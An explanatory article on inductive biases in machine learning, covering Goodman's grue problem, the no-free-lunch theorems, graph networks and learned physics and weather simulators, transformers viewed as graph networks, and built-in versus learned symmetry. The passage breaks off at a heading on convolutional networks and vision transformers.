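# Inductive biases and built-in structure for human-like machine learning

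## What an inductive bias is and where it comes from

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programmers write a procedure that finds a rule from examples, instead of writing the rule themselves. A program trained on ten thousand labelled photographs of cats and dogs, for example, must then label a new one. The training photographs do not strictly determine the answer, so the program needs some further assumption. People also rely on such assumptions all the time, often generalising from very few examples. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have long argued over which of people's assumptions a machine needs, and whether engineers should build them in or leave the machine to learn them.

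### Why data alone do not settle a generalisation

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past events place no logical restriction on future ones, and that people make predictions out of habit, expecting past regularities to continue. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman found this answer incomplete because any set of observations contains far too many regularities. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second predicts that it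 will be blue.

Goodman introduced a partner word, "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition contains a date. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "green" needs a date in its definition too. The form of the words therefore doesn't determine which hypothesis is right. Goodman's own solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes it, was to prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions than "grue".

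Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that philosophers had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. Goodman added a general argument that no account of induction could tell the continuations apart, and Norton holds that this argument fails because of the perfect symmetry it requires. Even if Norton is right, the older difficulty remains, and it is the one that matters for a learning program, because the program's preference for green has to come from something other than the emeralds it has observed.

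### A worked example with three inputs

A function with three inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, has 2³ = 8 possible input rows. Each row can have either output, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner is given the outputs for five rows (000, 001, 010, 100 and 111). Whatever those outputs are, 2³ = 8 functions fit them, one for each way of filling in the unseen rows 011, 101 and 110. On each unseen row, four of these functions output 0 and four output 1. A learner that considers only fit to the data therefore has no reason to prefer either output, so it can reproduce the five rows it has memorised but can only guess the other three.

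The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument for bias in 1980 and defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins began their 1995 survey of bias selection with that definition. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) still uses it and presents it as the formal answer to Hume.

Suppose the five labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, in the order given above, and the learner assumes that one input alone decides the output. Only six functions meet that assumption, each copying or reversing one of the three inputs. The three reversing functions fail on 000, copying the second input fails on 010, and copying the third fails on 001. Only copying the first input fits all five labels, and it gives 0 for 011 and 1 for both 101 and 110. The assumption therefore determines three outputs that the data left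 open. Those outputs may be wrong, because the function "1 if the first input is 1, or if both the others are" also fits the five labels but gives 1 for 011.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not show

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into general results, called no-free-lunch theorems. In the example, whatever a learner guesses for the three unseen rows, exactly one of the eight remaining functions matches all three guesses, three functions differ from the guesses on one row, three differ on two, and one differs on all three. If all functions are equally likely, the learner's expected error on unseen rows is one half, and so is that of a learner that makes the opposite guess on every row. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorems with the same 256 functions, using the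 example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell.

The result depends on weighting all functions equally, so it does not show that all learners do equally well in the actual world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because however many rows a learner has seen, the next one is still fifty-fifty. They find no good reason to assume this. Even without that assumption, any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has a bias, and none is universal. They also observe that many standard methods take both data and a model, which is an explicit class of candidate functions such as "one input decides". Learning theory can then justify the method relative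 to the model the user supplies.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving things about other distributions, not as a picture of the world. Wolpert describes the main lesson as being that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. Wolpert adds that pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough, since that alone does not tell anyone which algorithm to choose. Without an assumption about the problems, even cross-validation, which tests several methods on held-out data and keeps the best, has no formal advantage over keeping the worst.

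*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence about real problems using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Nearly all possible data can barely be compressed. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Real datasets, however, compress heavily. Goldblum and colleagues also reshaped tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the images had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single preference, for simple functions, serves a very wide range of problems.

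This is good evidence about the datasets people have collected so far. It does not meet Wolpert's demand for a justification that comes before any observation, and no evidence could, because using past datasets to predict future ones is itself induction. Goodman's difficulty also returns in a small way, because program length depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, the green hypothesis would be longer.

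### Where a bias sits in a neural network

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error on the examples, called the objective. The optimiser is the procedure that computes each adjustment.

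*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a network's inductive bias to its architecture (the fixed plan of units, connections and shared weights), its initial weights, the optimiser, the training procedure, any penalties on the weights and the objective. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, add the order in which examples arrive and data augmentation, which puts altered copies of the examples into the training set.

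A single unit is enough to illustrate most of these. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum of the three inputs reaches a threshold.

- Architecture: one such unit can represent only four of the eight functions that fit the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The other four would need more units.
- Initial weights and optimiser: weights of 1, 0, 0 with a threshold of 0.5 copy the first input. Weights of 2, 1, 1 with a threshold of 1.5 fit the same five rows but give 1 for 011. If the objective counts only mistakes, both settings score perfectly, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves.
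- Objective: a penalty on the squares of the weights changes that. The squares add up to 1 in the copying solution and to 6 in the other, and both clear the threshold by at least a half on every seen row, so the penalty favours copying.
- Data: suppose an engineer adds a copy of each example with the third input flipped and the label unchanged. The copies fill in all three missing rows, and they fill them in exactly as "copy the first input" would.

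Data are a source of inductive bias only in a limited sense, since the bias is by definition what the training examples do not supply. But the decision to flip the third input is an assumption about the task. So is the decision to start from weights already trained on other data, because whatever those data left in the weights acts as a bias on the new task.

In a large network, it is much harder to tell which source an inductive bias comes from, and only experiments that vary one source at a time can properly identify it. The optimiser is not the only source. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites work in which researchers drew weights at random, with no optimiser, until they found a set with low error. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way.

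### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A hard constraint makes some solutions impossible to represent. For example, no choice of weights makes the single unit output 1 exactly when the first input is 1 and the other two agree. To output 1 on 100 but 0 on 101 and 110, the unit would need negative second and third weights, and then 111 would fall below the threshold too. A soft preference, such as the penalty on squared weights, makes some solutions more likely without excluding any.

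The difference is easiest to see in the prior, the probability that a learner gives each candidate function before any data arrive. A hard version of "one input decides" gives all the probability to the six single-input functions. A soft version might give them half, or 1/12 each, and spread the other half over the remaining 250 functions, at 1/500 each. After the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the soft learner has "copy the first input" at 1/12 against seven rivals at 1/500 each, which gives copying a probability of about 86 per cent. If the labels are instead 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, as they would be under the rule "1 if any input is 1", the hard learner has no function left. The soft learner still has eight, including the true one, but they are equally probable, so it needs more rows to choose between them.

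Wilson argues that soft preferences are generally better, and that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The standard example of a hard constraint is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Wilson's simpler demonstration uses polynomials, curves of the form w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …. Limiting the curve to low powers of x is a hard constraint. The soft alternative allows powers up to the fifteenth but adds a penalty γʲwⱼ² for each term, with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalised curve is very nearly straight, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, an unpenalised fifteenth-order one and the penalised one on three problems, with training sets of different sizes.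 The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed both others throughout.

There is a theorem behind this. For a function h with prior probability P(h), trained on n independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

The bound depends on the prior probability of the function the learner chose, not on the number of functions it could have chosen. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, a function's expected error is at most 7 percentage points above its training error if its prior probability is one in a thousand, and at most 11 points above if it is one in a billion.

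So a flexible learner is safe as long as its preferences roughly suit the problem. The polynomial comparison is a weak test of this condition because the penalty suited the curves well. A badly chosen soft preference excludes nothing, but the learner needs more data to outweigh it. Battaglia and colleagues write that a strong bias makes a learner less flexible but lets it learn from fewer examples, and that it hurts when it does not match the task.

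### How to measure a bias

Researchers can't determine a large network's bias by inspecting its weights, so they infer it from behaviour. They train the network on examples that fit two different rules, then test it on cases where the rules disagree. In the three-input example, "copy the first input" and "1 if the first input is 1, or if both the others are" agree on seven of the eight rows, so only the network's output on 011 shows which rule it has learned. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses strings of symbols, where the rule is either to add two more of the same symbol or to double the number of symbols. Both rules turn two symbols into four, but with three symbols the first rule gives five and the second gives six.

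*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) defines the test precisely for language models, which are networks trained to continue text. The ambiguous examples go into the model's prompt, and the weights stay fixed. The two rules give opposite labels on every test item, and the labels are balanced. A model's accuracy on a rule is the share of test items on which its answer matches that rule. The two accuracies add up to 1, so a model that scores 0.9 on one rule scores 0.1 on the other and has a strong bias toward the first. A score of 0.5 means no strong bias either way, but a model that had learned nothing and was guessing would also score 0.5.

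*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) adds a second measurement. Two binary features give four combinations. The experimenters hold one back for testing and train the learner on different selections from the other three. The learner is applying a rule if adding combinations to its training makes no difference to its performance on the held-out one, and is relying on resemblance to particular examples if it makes a large difference.

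A score of this kind reflects the whole training set-up, not just the architecture. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a case from English grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the "is" of the main clause to the front. A learner that has seen only simple sentences could equally well conclude that the first "is" moves, which would give "is the dog that barking is hungry?". In 2018, researchers found that recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, learned the rule based on word order. A 2025 study used the same training data with a different training objective, and its models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

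### Two meanings of "human-like"

People who call for human-like learning may want sample efficiency, which means reaching a given level of performance from as little data as a person needs, or they may want a model to generalise as people do, mistakes included. Feinman (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, gives the usual example of sample efficiency, a child who learns what "fork" means from one fork or a handful. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019) directly measured how people generalise by teaching adults made-up words that stood for coloured symbols. The participants tended to assume that a new word meant a symbol that had no name yet, that each word stood for exactly one symbol, and that the symbols should appear in the same order as the words. The examples didn't require any of these assumptions, and not everyone made all three.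 One participant made the other two without assuming that each word stood for exactly one symbol.

The two often go together, since the assumptions people bring to a task help them learn it quickly. For example, children tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape, which helps with early word learning. But a machine can have either without the other. A program with "one input decides" built in needs only five rows to settle on an answer, whether or not a person would have made that assumption. And a network trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime might still make mistakes on the same sentences as people. An experiment therefore has to measure the kind of likeness it is meant to support, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

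## Graph networks and the assumption of entities and relations

People describe most situations as a set of separate things and the relations between them, such as cups on a table or towns along a road. In a 2018 position paper, Battaglia and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, argued that engineers should build this assumption into neural networks, and proposed an architecture for doing so called the graph network.

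Battaglia and colleagues aimed for combinatorial generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows how to take a flight and find a restaurant can go to San Diego and eat at an Indian restaurant there without having practised that trip. Earlier AI researchers pursued this ability through logic, grammars and other explicit structures, which also reduced the need for data and computing when both were expensive. Deep learning gave up much of that structure in exchange for flexibility. Battaglia and colleagues wanted to keep some structure and some flexibility. In a graph network, engineers fix the pattern of the computation, and training determines the functions inside it.

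### Entities, relations and rules

In the paper's terms, an entity is an element with attributes, such as a ball with a size and a mass. A relation is a property that holds between entities, such as "heavier than". Relations can have their own attributes, such as the value of X in "more than X times heavier than". They can also depend on the surroundings. For example, "falls faster than" holds between a stone and a feather in air but not in a vacuum. A rule is a function that takes entities and relations and returns new ones. In a neural network, the entities and relations are vectors (lists of numbers), and the rules are small trained networks.

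Every standard type of layer already has some assumption about entities and relations built in. Battaglia and colleagues compare four types by asking what the entities are, which of them interact, and where the layer reuses weights.

| Layer | Entities | Which entities interact | Where the layer reuses its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Units | All with all | Nowhere |
| Convolutional | Points on a grid, such as pixels | Neighbours | At every position |
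| Recurrent | Steps in a sequence | Each step with the next | At every step |
| Graph network | Nodes | Whichever pairs the input lists | On every edge and at every node |

A fully connected layer assumes very little, because each input can affect each output through its own weight. Convolutional and recurrent layers assume much more, but they need data arranged in a grid or a sequence, and many collections have no natural order. For example, a solar system's centre of mass does not depend on the order in which its planets are listed. A fully connected network has separate weights for each place in the list, so it would have to learn from examples that all 40,320 orderings of eight planets give the same answer. A simple remedy is to apply the same function to every planet and average the results.

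Every planet pulls on every other, so an average is not enough to predict where each one will go next. If xᵢ is the state of planet i, its new state could be x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)), where g computes the pull of planet j on planet i and f computes the resulting motion. If the system also has moons, an engineer might ignore the pull between moons of different planets and sum over only the remaining pairs. A graph is a collection of things, called nodes, together with a list of the pairs that interact, called edges.

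### The graph-network block

The graphs in the 2018 paper have a vector vᵢ for each node, a vector eₖ for each edge and one further vector u for the whole system. Each edge runs in one direction, from a sender s to a receiver r. For balls joined by springs, vᵢ could hold a ball's position, velocity and mass, eₖ a spring's stiffness and rest length, and u the strength of gravity. A graph-network block takes such a graph and returns the same nodes and edges with new vectors, in six steps:

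1. Update every edge: e′ₖ = φₑ(eₖ, vᵣ, vₛ, u)
2. For every node i, pool the edges that end there: ēᵢ = ρ₁(all e′ₖ with receiver i)
3. Update every node: v′ᵢ = φᵥ(ēᵢ, vᵢ, u)
4. Pool all the edges: ē = ρ₂(all e′ₖ)
5. Pool all the nodes: v̄ = ρ₃(all v′ᵢ)
6. Update the system's vector: u′ = φᵤ(ē, v̄, u)

The three φ functions are usually small neural networks, and the block uses the same φₑ for every edge and the same φᵥ for every node. The ρ functions are simple operations such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. For balls connected by springs, step 1 could compute the force along each spring, step 2 the total force on each ball, and step 3 each ball's new velocity and position. Steps 4 to 6 could add up the energy of the whole system. Battaglia and colleagues note that this order is a convention, and that a block can also update the system's vector first and the edges last.

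Because a block takes in a graph and outputs a graph, engineers can chain several blocks together. The updated edge vectors are called messages, and chaining blocks is called message passing. Each additional block lets information travel one edge further.

### A row of balls and springs

Suppose that springs of rest length 1 and stiffness 2 join three balls in a row, with ball A at position 0, B at 1 and C at 3. Each spring supplies two edges, one in each direction. Let the edge function be Hooke's law, which gives the force on the receiver as

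stiffness × (1 − rest length / |xₛ − xᵣ|) × (xₛ − xᵣ)

The spring between A and B is at its rest length, so both of its messages are 0. The spring between B and C has length 2. Its message to B is 2 × (1 − ½) × 2 = +2, a pull to the right, and its message to C is 2 × (1 − ½) × (−2) = −2. Adding the messages at each ball gives forces of 0 on A, +2 on B and −2 on C.

If a fourth ball, D, is placed at position 5 and joined to C, the new spring also has length 2, so the same edge function gives +2 for C and −2 for D. Ball C now receives −2 and +2, which cancel, and the net forces on the four balls are 0, +2, 0 and −2. The network needs no new weights or retraining. A network that had learned Hooke's law from rows of three balls would also handle rows of four or forty, but only if the springs were stretched about as far as those in its training data. If D were at position 9, its spring would have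 length 6, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the learned function is right at that length.

A fully connected network for three balls has one set of weights for each of three input positions, and none for a fourth. An engineer could add a spare input and hold it at zero during training, but the network wouldn't learn to use it, because weights that only multiply zero don't affect the error. The network must also learn the spring between A and B separately from the one between B and C. In a graph network, every edge in every scene is a training example for the same function. Battaglia and colleagues point out that one scene with four balls, all joined to one another, supplies twelve examples.

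The numbering of the balls makes no difference either. If the list runs C, A, D, B, the edges still join the same balls and every message keeps its value. Ball C receives +2 and −2, which sum to 0 in either order. The forces come out as 0, 0, −2 and +2, so each ball has the same force as before. This depends on the pooling operation. If ρ₁ subtracted the second message from the first, the result for C would be −4 or +4, depending on which spring came first in the list. A sum also accepts any number of messages, which is necessary here because the end balls receive one and the middle balls two. Results for the whole system don't change at all under renumbering. The springs' total energy is 1 with three balls and 2 with four, whatever the order. However, nothing in the block ensures the right response to rotating the system in space.

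### Learned simulators

Two years before the position paper, Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, tested an early form of this block on three kinds of simulated two-dimensional system: bodies that attract one another by gravity, balls that bounce in a box, and a string of masses and springs that falls onto a fixed disc. For each kind, they trained the network on a million examples to predict every object's velocity one millisecond later. With six bodies under gravity, its mean squared error was 0.25. The error was 79 for a fully connected network that received the same data as one long list, and 82 for a baseline that assumed velocities never change.

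The researchers then ran the trained networks on systems of other sizes, and compared them with networks trained at those sizes.

| System | Size in training | Size in test | Error | Error of a network trained at the test size | Error if velocities never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 6 bodies | 3 bodies | 0.052 | 0.21 | 45 |
| Gravity | 6 bodies | 12 bodies | 7.8 | 5.2 | 166 |
| Bouncing balls | 6 balls | 9 balls | 0.004 | 0.0019 | 0.084 |
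| String | 15 masses | 30 masses | 0.00074 | 0.00066 | 0.010 |

The network trained on six bodies did better on three than one trained on three, perhaps because its training data contained more varied interactions between pairs. On systems of more than six bodies it lost some accuracy but was still far more accurate than the constant-velocity guess. This is good evidence for combinatorial generalisation. The comparison with the fully connected network is harder to interpret, because the interaction network also used differences between positions, so its predictions did not depend on where in space a scene took place. The gap between 0.25 and 79 therefore reflects more than one built-in assumption. The network was also trained on a million examples, so the result does not show that it can learn from little data as people do.

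Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, applied the approach to water, sand and a sticky material they called goop. Each node is a particle. The program draws an edge between any two particles within a fixed distance, and redraws the edges at every time step as the particles move. After ten rounds of message passing, the network predicts each particle's acceleration. They trained one network on water running over ramps, in scenes of about 2,500 particles, then tested it on a scene that grew to 28,000 particles as more water flowed in, and on another with 32 times the area and 85,000 particles. They report that the motion in the 28,000-particle scene looked similar to the true simulation. This is a judgement by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the error figures of 2016.

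In other tests, some built-in assumptions helped and others hurt. Giving the network only the relative positions of particles clearly improved accuracy, as expected, because the laws of motion are the same everywhere. Forcing all ten rounds to use the same weights reduced accuracy. An earlier simulator needed a special mechanism to keep a solid box rigid as it floated in water, but the new network learned to do this from a label for each particle's material.

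Weather forecasting is now the most prominent use. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model of the same name that is a graph network throughout. The model transfers the state of the atmosphere from a grid of about a million points to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, passes messages for 16 rounds and transfers the result back. On 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, it outperformed the leading physics-based system for single forecasts, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs.

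Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a successor that predicts the paths and strength of tropical cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, and the US National Hurricane Center used it in the 2025 season. Its design comes from *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025). Graph networks carry the data to and from the mesh, and a graph transformer between them gives each message a learned weight according to its relevance.

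This model also uses its shared functions to produce many possible forecasts. It adds a random vector of just 32 numbers, which alters the computation in the same way at every point on the globe. Training scores each location separately, yet the forecasts form coherent weather patterns, which Alet and colleagues attribute partly to this sharing. We can't tell from these results how much of the accuracy comes from the graph, because the training data, the objective and the model size also changed.

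### Limits of message passing

The most basic difficulty is that someone has to supply the graph. It is obvious which pairs of objects are connected in a system of springs, but not in a photograph, and Battaglia and colleagues acknowledged that no method could yet reliably extract separate entities from raw sensory data. Finding objects in pixels has since become a research field. Even when the entities are known, the relations may not be, and they may change as objects touch, separate or break apart. One option is to compute the edges by a rule, as the particle simulator does with its fixed distance, though someone must still choose the distance. Another is to connect every node to every other and learn during training which edges matter, but the amount of computation grows quickly, since 85,000 particles would have more than seven billion edges.

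Message passing also cannot tell certain graphs apart, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two separate triangles of the same nodes. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, and all the neighbours are alike, so all twelve nodes receive the same messages and have the same vector after every round. The pooled results are equal too, because both graphs have the same number of nodes and edges. For example, a network given only atoms and bonds would return the same answer for cyclohexane, whose carbon atoms form a ring of six, and two cyclopropane molecules, whose carbon atoms form two rings of three.

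Numbering the nodes would remove the ambiguity, but then the result could depend on the numbering. A better solution is to give each node information about its place in the graph. In *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, Joshi (2025) describes graph transformers that do this and also let distant nodes exchange messages directly, and argues that they overcome the limitation. The limitation hardly arises in most physical simulations, because particles at different positions already have different vectors or different distances to their neighbours.

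Distance is a more practical problem. After m rounds, a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most m edges away, unless the system's vector u carries information between them. In the row of four balls, a change at A takes three rounds to affect D. Adding rounds extends the reach but causes a problem called over-squashing. If every node has three neighbours and the graph has no loops, 3,069 other nodes lie within ten edges of any given node. The relevant information about all of them has to fit into one vector, which in the particle simulator has 128 numbers.

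Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that more rounds and a larger connection distance each reduced the error but required more computation. GraphCast uses long-range edges instead. Lam and colleagues built its mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners, by dividing each triangle into four six times and keeping the edges from every stage. A message between opposite corners of the icosahedron takes three rounds along the original edges, compared with 192 along the shortest edges alone.

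### The transformer as a graph network

Joining everything to everything, at whatever cost, is in effect what a transformer does. The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token i a vector hᵢ. Each layer then updates the vectors by an operation called attention:

- score of token j for token i: aᵢⱼ = (Qhᵢ) · (Khⱼ)
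- weight: wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(aᵢₘ)
- pooled message: mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Vhⱼ
- new vector: h′ᵢ = φ(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and the layer uses the same three for every token. The weights for each token add up to 1. For example, three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 have weights of about ¼, ¼ and ½.

These are the steps of a graph-network block. The tokens are nodes, the edge function computes a score and a message Vhⱼ for each pair, the pooling operation is a weighted sum, and φ is the node update. Joshi shows that the equations match those of a graph attention network, an existing type of graph network, except that the sums run over all tokens instead of a node's listed neighbours. In this sense, a transformer is a graph network on a complete graph, where every node is joined to every other. *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020) made this observation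 earlier, and the 2018 position paper had already counted attention among the variants of its block.

The standard transformer lacks some parts of the full graph network block. It has no vector for the whole system, and its edges have no attributes, so a spring's stiffness would have to go into the vectors of the balls. In language models that write text, each token receives messages only from itself and earlier tokens, so half the edges are missing. When all the edges are present, the pooling ignores order, so the network would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of words. Engineers therefore add position information to each token's vector, and training determines how the network uses it.

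Graph networks and transformers differ mainly in how they handle relations between entities. In a graph network, two nodes without an edge between them cannot affect each other directly. A transformer can give any pair a large or small weight, so it has to learn from data which pairs matter. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) uses a transformer because, it argues, designing a graph by hand takes extensive expert knowledge and may still produce a poor one. With a transformer, the designer only has to decide what the tokens are.

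The transformer, the most widely used architecture, applies the same learned functions to all entities and all pairs of entities, but it works without a list of relations drawn up in advance. Its success therefore supports the 2018 argument for sharing functions and weakens the argument for specifying relations. However, its popularity is partly due to hardware. Joshi points out that current chips are very fast at the large matrix multiplications that transformers need, and much slower at looking up each node's neighbours, so graph networks usually take far longer to train.

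Work on molecules tests more directly whether a network can learn the relations for itself. Graph networks for molecules usually join atoms that lie within a hand-chosen distance. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer to predict energies and forces from only the types and coordinates of the atoms and overall properties such as charge. In the early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range in which engineers usually set the cut-off. In later layers, the range grew where atoms were sparse, which a fixed cut-off cannot do.

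Attention weights need not correspond to physical forces, so the researchers also invented energy laws in which the energy of a pair of atoms falls as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, where r is the distance between them. The exponents they recovered from the attention weights were in nearly the same order as the true ones, but their values were far off when data were scarce and the model was small, and improved as the dataset and model grew. On real molecules, a transformer with a billion parameters was competitive in accuracy with a physics-based graph network given the same training data and computing budget. The hand-made graph is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy when the dataset is very large, but the experiment gives less reason to drop it when data are scarce.

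A graph with explicitly listed edges also keeps an advantage as systems grow, because a missing edge contributes nothing however many nodes there are. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so the weights on irrelevant tokens add up. If a transformer has learned to give each irrelevant token a thousandth of the weight of the one that matters, ten irrelevant tokens take about 1% of the total weight, but a thousand take half.

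Forecasters at the European Centre combine graph networks with transformers. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which graph networks transfer data between the weather grid and a coarser internal grid, and a transformer processes the data on the internal grid. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a version for forecasts up to 46 days ahead, keeps this design. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the internal grid has about 40,000 points, so full attention would involve some 1.6 billion pairs in every layer. The transformer instead uses a sliding window, which in effect restores a list of edges by letting each point exchange messages with only a limited band of others.

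## Building in symmetry or learning it from data

A symmetry is a change to the input that has a known effect on the correct output, such as shifting an image sideways, rotating a molecule, or renumbering the objects in a graph. Engineers can build a symmetry into the architecture as a hard constraint or let the network learn it from data. A graph network, for example, has the renumbering symmetry built in, so its prediction for each object doesn't depend on how the objects are numbered. Because engineers often know the symmetry exactly, it is a good test case for the wider question of what to build in. Several groups have compared the two approaches, and their results conflict.

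### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an input, g a transformation such as a rotation, and f the function that a network computes. The function is invariant if the transformation leaves its output unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly:

f(gx) = g f(x)

A two-atom molecule illustrates both equivariance and invariance. Suppose one atom is at (0, 0), the other is at (2, 0), and they attract each other with a force of strength 1. The force on the first atom is (1, 0). If the molecule makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise about the first atom, the second atom moves to (0, 2) and the force on the first becomes (0, 1). The force has made the same quarter-turn as the molecule, so it is equivariant. The energy depends only on the distance between the atoms, which is still 2, so the energy is invariant.

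A network that treats coordinates as plain numbers has to learn from data that rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. If all its training molecules lay along the horizontal axis, the data would not determine its output for a vertical one. A simple way to build the symmetry in is to have the network compute a number s from the distance between two atoms alone, and multiply it by the vector r that joins them. A rotation R does not change lengths, so s(|Rr|) Rr = R(s(|r|) r), whatever function s the network learns. Hooke's law has this form. Alternatively, the network can predict only the energy, and the forces can be derived from the energy's slope. As Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, an invariant energy always gives forces that rotate correctly.

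Some equivariant networks also use features that describe directions in more detail than a single arrow can. For example, if an atom has two identical neighbours on opposite sides, the arrows to them add up to zero, as if the atom had no neighbours. Higher-order features, called tensors, can distinguish the two cases. An order-0 feature is a number, an order-1 feature is an arrow, and features of order 2 and above describe finer patterns.

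### How convolution shares weights

A convolutional layer builds in equivariance to shifts by using the same weights at every position. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one on its right turns a row of seven pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 0, into six outputs, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0. The 1 and −1 mark the edges of the bright patch. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, the same pattern one place further along. The largest output is 1 in both cases, so a network that keeps only the largest output is invariant to the shift. The filter has only two weights, compared with 42 for a fully connected layer with seven inputs and six outputs.

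In practice, convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant to shifts, partly because many discard some outputs to save computation. If the layer above kept only its first, third and fifth outputs, it would return 0, 0, 0 for the original row and 0, 1, −1 for the shifted one, so it would miss the patch in one position and detect it in the other. Ordinary convolution also doesn't guarantee equivariance to rotation.

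### Augmentation and penalties

Data augmentation encourages the same symmetries without changing the architecture. For molecules, the training program rotates each example at random, together with its forces. Another soft method adds a penalty to the objective. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) used this form:

total error = error on the original + λ × average error on M randomly rotated copies

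This is close to augmentation, except that every training step includes both the original and the copies. Other penalties compare f(gx) with g f(x), so they don't need correct answers.

According to *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026), an equivariant architecture guarantees a symmetry whatever the data but restricts the network's weights, whereas data augmentation leaves the weights free but makes the network only approximately equivariant. In *SEIS* (2026), for example, augmentation raised a score for the equivariance of image networks' internal representations from about 0.45 to 0.62. Averaging the network's outputs over every transformation can remove the remaining error when there are only a few transformations. For quarter-turns, a program can run the network on all four orientations, turn the outputs back and take their mean. There are infinitely many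 rotations by arbitrary angles, so a program can average over only a random sample of them, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

Augmentation, like an equivariant architecture, requires the engineer to know the symmetry. A network can also learn a symmetry from unaltered data if the data contain similar patterns in many orientations. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), convolutional networks learned to sharpen coarse images of turbulent flow in a channel. They became more nearly equivariant to rotation as the number of training samples grew, even without augmentation. The effect was weaker near the channel's wall, as one would expect, because a wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

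### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

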